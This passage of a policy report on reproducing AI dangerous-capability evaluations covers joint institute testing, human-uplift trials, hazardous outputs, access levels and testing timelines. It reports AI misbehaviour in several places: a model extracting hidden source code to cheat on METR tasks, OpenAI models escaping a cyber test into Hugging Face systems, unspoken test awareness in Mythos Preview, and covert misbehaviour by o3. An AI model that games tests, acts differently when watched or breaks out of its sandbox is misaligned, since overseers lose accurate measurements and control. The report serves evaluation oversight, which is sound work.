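| Singapore's office tasks, fully correct and safe | Model B | 58.3% | – | – | 35.0% |
| South Korea's office tasks, fully correct | Model C | 65.4% | – | – | 50.0% |

GSM8K also shows the opposite problem from the cyber range. The remaining gap between the British and American scores is 1.6 points, about twice its standard error, so it would just pass a simple significance test, but hardly any decision would depend on it. The larger the test, the smaller the gap that counts as significant, which is another reason to judge agreement by a margin.

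The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, which examined whether results change with the language of the test. The third moved on to agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the third exercise's results in July 2025. In the cyber tests, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran Models E and F on Intercode and on Cybench, a set of 40 harder hacking tasks. They started from a common baseline, and each then varied different settings.

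The settings mattered less than the institutes had expected. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the overall success rate in the main statistical analysis. Doubling the budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The budget finding no longer holds as general advice, because Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens on UK AISI's range. A team therefore can't assume that a setting that had no effect on one model won't affect the next.

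Faults in the test environment probably did more damage. Seah and colleagues found signs of such faults in the Intercode transcripts for 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The faults didn't cause all of these failures, because models could sometimes work around them. But one task gave the wrong file name, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Another required downloading a file from the internet, which the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time.

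The published account is inconsistent about which model is more sensitive to temperature. In the detailed analysis, higher temperatures hurt Model E and barely affect Model F, but the names are reversed in the list of key findings and in UK AISI's summary. The charts and figures support the detailed analysis, so this looks like a simple mistake, but a reader who saw only the summary would choose settings suited to the other model.

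The closest thing to a direct comparison of two teams came in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singaporean and South Korean institutes tested three models on 12 office tasks, such as welcoming new employees without emailing their passwords to anyone. Both institutes used the same scoring criteria and AI judge, and ran every task ten times with each model. But each built its own software, and South Korea connected its agents to a real Slack workspace while Singapore used an imitation.

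The institutes' results were within 5 points of each other on most of the headline comparisons. The exception was Model B on Singapore's tasks, where 35 of 60 runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore and 21 of 60 were in South Korea. The gap came from correctness, since nearly every run was safe in both places. If all the runs were independent, Fisher's test would give a *p* of about 0.02. But with six headline comparisons, the chance that at least one would look this unusual by luck is about 10%. Baek and colleagues conclude that independently built software makes results hard to reproduce. That is plausible, but this gap alone is only moderate evidence for it.

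Another gap is at least partly due to how unfinished runs were counted. On South Korea's tasks, Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of Singapore's runs and 50.0% of South Korea's. But Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that reached the step limit. Counting those as failures changes the figure from 34 successes in 52 runs to 34 in 60, or 56.7%, which removes more than half of the gap. A pre-registered rule about unfinished runs would have prevented that part of the gap.

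The two institutes agreed on the most useful conclusion, that no model handled all the tasks both correctly and safely, but disagreed on which model was the most accurate overall. That disagreement would matter to a buyer choosing between the models, but might not matter to a regulator deciding whether to let any of them access personal data. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next guidance will focus particularly on agents.

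### One set of transcripts, three time horizons

Two teams can also disagree about a model when they use the same test runs. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 50% reliability, based on the same tests. The model had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

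If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours). If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

No way of scoring an attempt that ended in cheating is clearly right. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. And if the question is whether a model is dangerous at hacking, finding a vulnerability in the test software may itself be relevant evidence.

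A team that received only the final number could not see any of this. A team that reanalysed the transcripts could find the cheating attempts, check whether it agreed with METR about each one, and recalculate the result under every rule. An exact rerun would be less helpful, because the model would probably cheat again and the second team would face the same choice of rule. The amount of cheating could also change, since METR believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats.

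METR still reached a conclusion about risk, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so an outside team checking that conclusion would need those scores as well as METR's transcripts.

### Trials with people

In a human-uplift trial, researchers compare people who have help from an AI model with people who don't. These trials come closer than tests of the model alone to measuring how much it could help someone cause harm, but they are much harder to repeat.

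Hong and colleagues (2026) describe the 153-person laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly divided novices into a group that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Participants worked on tasks that together represented a multi-stage virology procedure. The researchers pre-registered the trial, and the investigators didn't know which group each participant was in.

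Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core stages, or about four and five people (*p* = 0.759). In a later analysis combining the individual tasks, the researchers estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is evidence against a very large effect from those models, but it is consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling of the chance of success.

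A second trial of the same size could easily produce a different result by chance. If the true completion rate were 6.6% without AI and twice that with it, the researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be over 600 novices, each needing laboratory space and supervision.

The second team would have to recruit new participants, because anyone who has spent a summer practising laboratory work is no longer a novice. The new group might have more science education or more experience with chatbots than the first.

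A second team needs time to raise money, get ethical approval and recruit participants, so its trial might start a year after the original, when the company may no longer offer the model. A developer that wanted its uplift results to be reproducible would have to keep the same version running, with the same system prompt and filters, until the second trial's last participant finished. If the model were updated halfway through a three-month trial, people in the same group would receive different help, and the researchers might not notice.

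Testing a newer model would be a replication rather than a reproduction. It would often be more practical, and perhaps more useful, since governments mostly want to know about the models people can use now. But if novices with a 2026 model did far better than those with the internet alone, Hong and colleagues could still have been right about the models of mid-2025.

If the researchers save the conversations and laboratory records, another team can rescore the results without recruiting participants. Replaying the original participants' prompts to the old model is less informative, because people choose each question after reading the last answer. Once the model gives a slightly different reply, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer fits.

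Comparisons between trials also go wrong when people mix up their measures. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says that AI made non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. The CSIS piece reports 4.7 times the *odds*, which is a different measure. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54% of the AI group succeeded, or 2.7 times the success rate.

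### When a reproduction fails

Suppose one team reports that a model solves 45% of a set of cyber tasks, and a second team gets 15%, well outside the agreed margin. The second team has shown that either the published number depends on something the two teams didn't share, or one of them made a mistake. It hasn't shown which team was wrong, let alone that anyone was dishonest. For example, Singapore's original GSM8K score was an honest result from software with the wrong settings.

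The easiest next step is for each team to score the other's transcripts. If both teams score one set at 45% and the other at 15%, the grading isn't the problem, and they can swap harnesses. If the second team also gets about 45% with the first team's harness, its own harness was the likely cause. If it still gets 15%, the teams should check the servers and confirm that they have the same weights.

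The direction of the disagreement also matters, because a genuine success shows that a model can do a task even if other teams got none, while failures are much weaker evidence. A model that fails ten times could still have a success rate as high as about 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and an attacker with ten attempts at that rate would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. So if a developer reports no successes in ten attempts and an outside team gets four in ten, the developer can't defend its claim by averaging the two results to 20%. It has to show that the four successes came from cheating or faulty grading, or accept that the model has the ability.

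When the second score is lower, someone should read both sets of transcripts before the developer treats the original warning as a false alarm. They should look for signs of weak elicitation in the second run or cheating in the first.

All of this requires the two teams to read each other's transcripts. That was easy for the institutes that tested Llama, because the transcripts contained school maths, but it would be much harder after a disputed biology test.

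## Which outputs are hazardous, and who decides?

Before a second team can check a disputed biology test, someone has to decide which of its outputs are hazardous. They have to restrict outputs that could help an attacker while still leaving outsiders enough to check.

### From a percentage to a working attack

The table lists the outputs of a test, roughly in order of the harm they could do if they spread. The last column gives a reasonable default, not an established rule.

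| Output | What a stranger could learn from it | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate scores | Which models are most capable | Everyone |
| Item-level scores | Which of a model's answers to trust | The second team |
| Test questions | Which steps experts think are hard | The second team, plus an example or two for the public |
| Elicitation methods | How to get more out of similar models | The second team, plus a general description for the public |
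| Transcripts | The answers, including useful near misses | Cleared graders |
| Working artefacts | Something usable with little further skill | As few people as possible |

Cleared graders are subject experts allowed to read hazardous outputs so they can score them. Working artefacts include copies of a model with extra training in a dangerous skill and programs that break into real systems.

Aggregate scores rarely help anyone do harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives examples of details that could be a security risk, such as how to acquire weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. An overall percentage contains none of these, but a table comparing the scores of freely downloadable models would show a criminal which one to download.

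Item-level scores can show a novice which of a model's answers to trust. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, and a model answers one question about each step and gets six right. A novice who knows only the total can't tell which six are right, and there are 210 possible combinations. With the item-level scores, the novice would know which six to use and would need help with only the other four steps.

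A second team has good reason to want those per-question scores, though. Two teams can each report a score of 60% on the same 100 questions and still disagree on 80 of them, and the totals would not show it. Even published totals can reveal the result on a single question. If a developer reports 18 correct answers out of 30, and then 17 out of 29 after dropping a leaked question, anyone can work out that the model got the dropped question right.

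Experts tend to write test questions about the steps where people usually fail, so a full set of questions reveals those steps even without answers, while a single example reveals much less. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) criticises Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 for describing a private set of 33 bioweapons questions so generally that readers could hardly interpret the results. It argues that one example, redacted if necessary, would have helped a lot.

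Testers hide some questions because they are hazardous and others only to prevent contamination. They should record which reason applies, because a team can publish a set of questions after retiring it only if the questions are harmless.

Leaking an elicitation method can be worse than leaking an individual answer, because a prompt that draws better answers from a model may also work on questions the testers never asked. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how much biomedical detail models disclose under pressure, addresses this risk by publishing its scoring rubric, analysis code and aggregate results, but only redacted templates for its four families of elicitation and sanitized descriptions of its 24 core scenarios. Placeholders replace sensitive names, quantities and procedures. Outsiders can check the statistics and see how the test works, but they would need restricted access to rerun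 the exact prompts.

Grading makes a transcript more dangerous, because a novice who may not know which of ten plausible answers would work could find out from an expert's grades. Teams should store the grades separately from the transcripts. But a transcript adds little risk if anyone can get the same answer from a free model.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, proposed a way to make these judgments for research on bird flu. Its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) asks whether the research creates a risk of substantial harm, whether the harm could come soon, whether countermeasures are lacking, and whether someone could misuse the information with little further knowledge and easily available skills and materials. The board said that one of these factors could outweigh the rest,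 and conceded that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments". The questions suit AI outputs fairly well, and the answers differ considerably between fields.

### Nuclear, biological, cyber and deception tests

US nuclear-weapons information can be secret by law from the moment someone creates it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" to cover the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to generate energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most other US secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it.

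It is unclear how far this applies to authors who never had access to secrets. In 1979, a federal court temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had pieced together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on the question.

If the category covers text that a model composes from public sources, an answer about weapon design could be secret as soon as the model produces it. A physicist hired by the company to grade the answer would need a government clearance, and even telling the company that the answer was correct might reveal a secret. In practice the government decides what is hazardous, and a private team can't reproduce the test without its help.

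These strict rules cover nuclear weapons, the field in which text alone would help an ordinary person least. CSIS considers nuclear weapons by far the most difficult of the fields it compares, physically and institutionally, because no model can supply enriched uranium or a functioning weapons programme. The rules make more sense as a safeguard against a government that already has reactors and engineers and lacks only some of the knowledge.

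Most biological and chemical information has no such status. National Security Decision Directive 189, a US presidential order from 1985, keeps federally funded basic research open unless the government classifies it. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and David Relman argued that much research falls between open and classified, and that some of it may need restrictions. US policies from 2012 and 2014 added a review for the most worrying work, but only for seven types of experiments on 15 listed agents and toxins. These policies would not have covered a company's test of what information its AI model can provide, so companies have largely had to write their own rules.

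Imperiale also suggested slowing access to dangerous biological information for a while instead of hiding it for good. Other participants in the discussion replied that working out what is dangerous and developing countermeasures would be better than relying on secrecy. The two approaches can be combined, and NSABB thought it might be appropriate to delay releasing a finding until countermeasures were widely available. For a new disease, though, those countermeasures could take years.

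Software makers can often fix a flaw much faster. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the maker and waits, often about 90 days, before publishing the details, so that the maker can write and distribute a patch. Some test transcripts reveal real software flaws, and these can be published on the same schedule. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke out of a cyber test and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and CSIS notes that they exploited a previously unknown vulnerability.

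Patching a flaw doesn't remove the hazard completely, because some owners never install updates and the general method that the model used may still find other flaws. The 90 days should therefore apply to the description of the flaw, and a team should decide separately whether to release the prompts and tools that led to it. If a model attacks only an invented network with invented flaws, most of the transcript may be harmless from the start.

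Tests for deception often produce nothing hazardous. An attacker would learn almost nothing from a transcript in which a model lies to a fictional manager about a budget. A developer may still want to withhold it, because later models could learn to recognise the test or because it contains trade secrets. Both concerns are legitimate, but a contract can deal with most of them. These transcripts should be the easiest for outside teams to get, unless the scenario involves a subject such as laboratory biology, where the transcript itself could contain hazardous information.

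### The bird-flu papers

The main precedent for who decides comes from influenza research. In 2011, two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his to *Science*. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), a report for the US Congress, states that the NIH did not learn that the results could be misused until the researchers submitted them.

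The government asked NSABB for advice. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that eight members received the manuscripts by courier in October, with instructions to protect and then destroy them. The whole board eventually joined the review, which took five and a half weeks. The members unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

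The compromise depended on a secure system for giving the missing details to flu researchers and health officials with a legitimate need for them. The government said it was working on one. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that the editors of both journals were reserving judgment until they knew how the system would work.

The government failed to set it up in time. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they asked who would control access, who would qualify for it, and whether the information would stay confidential. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. Some thought it would achieve little, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Redaction also posed a diplomatic problem, because countries that supplied virus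 samples expected to share in the benefits of the research and might stop sending samples if they couldn't see the results.

Export law made things worse, because basic research is normally exempt from export controls only while researchers share it openly. The authors lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution, according to GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012). When the board met again in March, the organisers needed American and Dutch licences to let foreign experts read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies. A British and an American institute that agreed to keep their biology transcripts private could face a similar problem.

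Imperiale, who was on the board, said officials told members that legal and security obstacles ruled out sharing the details with only some people. In the board's own milder, later account, officials were still looking for a way to do this. Either way, members had to choose between full publication and none.

NSABB's members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish a revised version of Fouchier's. In the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, that they might improve the monitoring of flu viruses, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately and that its benefits would come slowly, if at all. Both groups had read the same manuscript and heard the same classified briefing. *Nature* published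 Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June after a further delay over Dutch export controls.

The board had reasons to change its position between the two votes. The authors had revised the papers, and Fouchier had clarified that his virus didn't kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The majority still wanted some further information kept out of his paper. But the lack of a middle option clearly mattered, so the second vote is poor evidence of what the board would have chosen if the sharing system had existed.

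### What each side learned

Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, thought officials had arranged the March meeting to produce the result they wanted. In a leaked letter, he complained that flu researchers with a stake in the outcome had dominated it, and he called the security briefing close to useless. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* also reports his warning that the board had only postponed the problem, because Fouchier already had another finding that could raise the same issues. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports an NIH official's reply that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance.

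The two journals reached opposite conclusions. *Nature* decided not to redact key findings or send them only to selected readers in future. Its editor, Philip Campbell, said in 2016 that the journal had since asked for technical assessments of six worrying papers and had rejected none because of the risk. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for sharing such details with people who need them. All the NSABB members, including the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, agreed that the government needed such a mechanism.

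The US government concluded that it should have noticed the problem sooner. Its new policy required agencies to look for risky projects while they were still under way. NIH checked 785 projects involving the listed pathogens and toxins and designated ten as dual-use research of concern, meaning research that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. Gottron and Shea warn that some dangerous results will still come as a surprise. Imperiale and Casadevall later wrote that the "dual use" label had not made clear which research needed extra scrutiny.

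The most useful lesson for AI testers is that the restricted channel has to exist before anyone needs it. In 2012, officials tried to set one up in a few months while journals waited and reporters asked questions. A developer and a second team can agree on readers, storage and export licences before testing starts. They can't predict every output, but they can decide in advance who will judge any they didn't expect.

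### Who should make the decision?

The developer sees the outputs first and has the most to gain from how they are labelled. Calling a transcript hazardous can hide a badly run test or a trade secret, and outsiders can't easily challenge the label without reading the transcript. But the developer may also want to understate the hazard, because admitting that the answers are dangerous comes close to admitting that the model is dangerous. If a developer reports that its model gave no meaningful help but won't let a vetted reviewer read the answers, it should have to explain why. It may have a good reason, such as keeping test questions private or withholding failed attempts that contain useful fragments.

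An outside evaluator has no product to sell, but it often depends on the developer for access to the next model, so disputing the developer's labels is awkward. It may overstate the hazard of its questions so that it can keep them private and reuse them. It may also be tempted to publish too much, since a vivid example attracts more attention than a percentage.

Governments know more than companies about who might misuse the information, and only a government can classify it. But officials are likely to be blamed for a leak and not for a mistake that secrecy hides, so they will tend to restrict too much. A government that conducts its own cyber operations may even prefer a flaw to stay secret and unpatched, while one eager to promote its AI industry could play down a hazard. Internal review doesn't fully solve these problems. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication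 of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes one critic, Ebright, who called the lack of independent oversight a very big weakness of the 2012 policy.

An independent panel avoids some of these conflicts, but the people who know most about a subject usually work in it. Flu researchers may underestimate the risks of flu research, as Osterholm suspected, while biosecurity specialists may underestimate its benefits. Panels are also slow. The NSABB took more than five weeks to review two manuscripts, so a similar body couldn't read thousands of transcripts before a model's release. It could instead approve the rules in advance, check a sample, and settle disputes.

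The developer or the evaluator should be able to restrict an output immediately, without anyone's permission, because they can lift the restriction later. Keeping it in place should be harder. After 90 days, say, vetted outside reviewers could get access automatically unless the panel agreed to withhold the output from them too. That would stop a company from hiding a bad test indefinitely, without putting anything hazardous on the internet.

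### Mistakes that secrecy protects

Overclassification means restricting information that doesn't need it, and its main harm to science is that mistakes go uncorrected. Singapore's institute corrected its low maths score because three teams could read the same transcripts. If those transcripts had been secret, the error would probably have remained. Campbell argued similarly that redacting key data or methods in biology hinders peer review and later research.

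Restricting too much can also make people careless. Gottron and Shea suggest that officials who spend most of their time clearing harmless projects may start to expect every project to be harmless. Similarly, a grader who has to treat 10,000 harmless transcripts as dangerous may be careless with the one that is dangerous.

The usual argument for caution is that a team can later release a transcript it restricted by mistake, losing only time, but can't recall one that has spread online. This argument is strong in the first days after a test, when nobody has read all the outputs.

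It is a weaker argument for lasting secrecy, because hidden mistakes can also do permanent damage. If a grading error makes a dangerous model look safe and nobody outside the company can read the transcripts, the company may publish the weights, which it can't take back either.

Much of this disagreement is about how many people should read the material. A few competent readers are usually enough to find a mistake. If each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a particular error and a 0.5% chance of leaking the material, five independent readers would have an 83% chance of catching the error and about a 2.5% chance of a leak. With 100 readers, someone would almost certainly catch the error, but the chance of a leak would rise to 39%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar ones, the first few readers bring most of the benefit and little of the risk. The readers have to be independent,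 because five colleagues who share the developer's assumptions may all miss the same mistake.

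## What access does an outside team need, and what risks does it bring?

A second team can check a disputed result only if the developer gives it the right version of the model, enough information to repeat the set-up, and enough time. This access is risky because the team could leak what it receives, someone could steal it from the team, or the model could do damage during the test.

### Levels of access

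Charnock and colleagues divide access into model access, information and time. With black-box access, a team can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access also lets the team, for example, fine-tune the model (train it further on the team's own data) and see token probabilities. With white-box access, the team can also read and change the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The developer can share information about its training data, how it deploys the model, its own test results and its safeguards.

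They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3. They don't list which results a second team could reproduce at each level, but this mostly follows from what the team would receive.

| Level | What the team gets | What it could reproduce | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs and written reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, switches for the filters, the system prompt | Question sets and simple agent tests, if the developer also shares the tasks and settings | Results that depend on fine-tuning or on the developer's own harness |
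| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings, a detailed description of the developer's tests | Tests of a model with extra training in a dangerous skill, and scores calculated from token probabilities | Exact reruns with the developer's harness, or a rescoring of its transcripts |
| AL3 | Also activations, the design of the developer's agent software, full internal reports and transcripts | Nearly any test of the model alone, including studies of its internal workings | Trials with people, which need new participants and months of access |

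These levels suit new evaluations better than reproductions. To repeat a biology test, a second team may need only black-box access to the model itself, in its helpful-only version, but it also needs the sampling settings, which come with AL2, and the harness and transcripts, which come with AL3. Charnock and colleagues say that a developer doesn't have to give the same level of access in every respect. For many reproductions, the best combination would be shallow access to the model and deep access to information about the test. This would also put the weights at little risk.

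An outside team needs white-box access to reproduce a result that came from inside the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Mythos Preview recognised that it was in a test. The model said it suspected a test at a rate of 0.8%, but Anthropic's analysis of its activations found unspoken signs of suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. A team with only the transcripts could check the 0.8% figure but not the 6.5% figure.

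To repeat Apollo Research's experiment with OpenAI's o3, a team also needs to be able to edit the model's reasoning while it works, not just send prompts and read outputs. When researchers deleted the model's reasoning about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.

Apollo Research proposes that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from this rule. For reproductions, though, it is hard to dispute, because a team without the same access can't run the same test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

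The access labels AL1 to AL3 don't mean the same thing in every paper. Charnock and colleagues include the model's raw reasoning and the system prompt at AL1, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the labels but places both at AL2. An evaluator that reports "AL1 access" should also list what it received.

### What a refusal can hide

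Suppose a model with its safeguards on is asked 100 questions about dangerous biology. It refuses 90, answers ten and gets six right, so it scores 6%. Its true ability could be anywhere from 6%, if it could have answered none of the refused questions correctly, to 96%, if it could have answered them all. A second team that reran the test perfectly would get 6% again and still couldn't tell where in that range the model falls.

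A test with safeguards on can therefore confirm that the model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Even a high score may understate the model's true ability.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show roughly what someone who stole the model or got round its protections could do with it, while tests with safeguards show what an ordinary customer could get from it. If a model has a dangerous ability but reliably refuses to use it, a company might reasonably sell access through an API, but publishing the weights would be reckless.

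A review of practice in early 2025 found that outside evaluators mostly tested versions with safeguards. Even when developers reported removing the safeguards, it was sometimes unclear how often the model still refused. Meta described some cyber tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some tasks. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without saying how low its refusal rate was. One reason for this uncertainty is that a model trained to refuse can still do so after a tester switches off the filters. A second team should therefore publish the number of refusals next to the score.

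The developer may also not have a helpful-only model. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so no earlier checkpoint has all the ability and none of the refusals. The developer then has to train a helpful-only version for the test, and the second team needs that exact version.

### Access after the next model arrives

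To rerun a disputed test, an outside team needs access to the original model, which the developer may have replaced by then. Charnock and colleagues use "stable access" for continued access to a model after newer versions supersede it, and consider it important for independent reruns. Testing the newer model instead would be a replication, and a different score wouldn't settle the dispute about the old one.

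Access to the version on sale may not be enough, because the original test may have used a different checkpoint. METR, for example, tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released. Charnock and colleagues also warn that models can change considerably during a long evaluation before release. A company that promises stable access should therefore identify the tested checkpoint by its hash and keep it available long enough for someone to read the report, object to it, and raise the money for a rerun.

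### Where the second team works

A special API is probably the easiest way to give an outside team access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the developer can allow the team extra functions, such as fine-tuning or viewing token probabilities. But the team can't hash the weights or hide its questions from the developer, and rate limits may prevent it from making enough attempts for a statistically useful result.

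A team working on the developer's premises can ask engineers about odd results and may itself be able to check the weights' hash. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying an October 2026 TechCrunch report, says the researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own.

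The public may still learn little from an outside team's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. A few weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. That review was easier to publish in full, but reading a report only lets outsiders check its reasoning, not rerun anything. Neither project reproduced a dangerous-capability test.

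A government institute with its own copy of the weights could verify the hash, keep its questions private, and rerun a test years later even if the company had closed. It would need suitable hardware and the developer's serving software. The institute would also become a second target for thieves, and officials might be tempted to use a helpful-only model for their own cyber operations.

A developer that shares a model's weights can quickly lose control of them. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone then posted the whole model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A security-conscious institute would presumably guard a copy better than a large group of academics, but a leak can't be undone.

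A supervised secure room is better suited to reading than to long test runs. Visitors can study transcripts and internal reports on machines with no network connection, while an escort makes sure they don't take copies. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use document rooms, escorts and staff screening. The room could also contain a terminal connected to the model, but someone would have to supervise a ten-day cyber test throughout.

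For most question-based tests, it would be sensible for the second team to rerun the tests through an API and read the first team's transcripts in a secure room. This gives the second team what it needs without moving the weights. Confidential computing, which stops a machine's owner from reading a program's memory, might eventually reduce how much each side has to trust the other.

### From three working days to three weeks

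Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. Outside testers have usually had much less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had made public.

| Model | Outside tester | Reported time | Approximate weekdays |
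|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days | 11 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | Three working days | 3 |
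| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |

GPT-5 comes closest to the Code's figure. METR received its first checkpoint of the model four weeks (20 weekdays) before release, although it isn't clear whether its access lasted that whole time. At the other extreme, Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

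The list may not be representative. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results, and many companies don't publish access times. The entries also mix access time with testing time, and a team that had a model for seven days didn't necessarily spend seven days testing it.

One project after the list's last entry, GPT-5.5, was much longer. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026 took 11 weeks and covered unreleased models. METR was studying how much AI accelerates the company's research, so this doesn't show that testers now get 11 weeks with a new model before its release.

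Short access periods are especially awkward for long agent tests. The invented cyber test from the manifest has 300 attempts of up to eight hours each. If the team can run ten at once and every attempt uses its full time, the test takes ten days of continuous running, so a seven-day access period would be too short. Twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, would be enough to run the test twice and spend eight days fixing problems from the first run.

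Developers can fairly object that long evaluations before release delay the product and occupy staff. Starting the reproduction after release can avoid most of the delay, as long as the developer keeps the checkpoint, but the public would already be using the model if the second team found a mistake. When a result is close to a threshold, it would be better to hold the release until the reproduction is finished.

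### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their report for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. It describes seven categories of security risk from giving outsiders access to a closed model. It adds "weaponisation", the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

| Risk | What could happen | Kinds of access rated high | Examples of controls |
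|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the outputs | Reading the model's internals | Protected hardware, no way to export files |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Training data | Approval based on need to know |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden behaviour | Changing the model's internals | None listed separately |
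| Safety bypass | Someone gets round the model's safeguards | Prompts and outputs, changing the internals | Isolated fine-tuning, agreed rules for disclosure |
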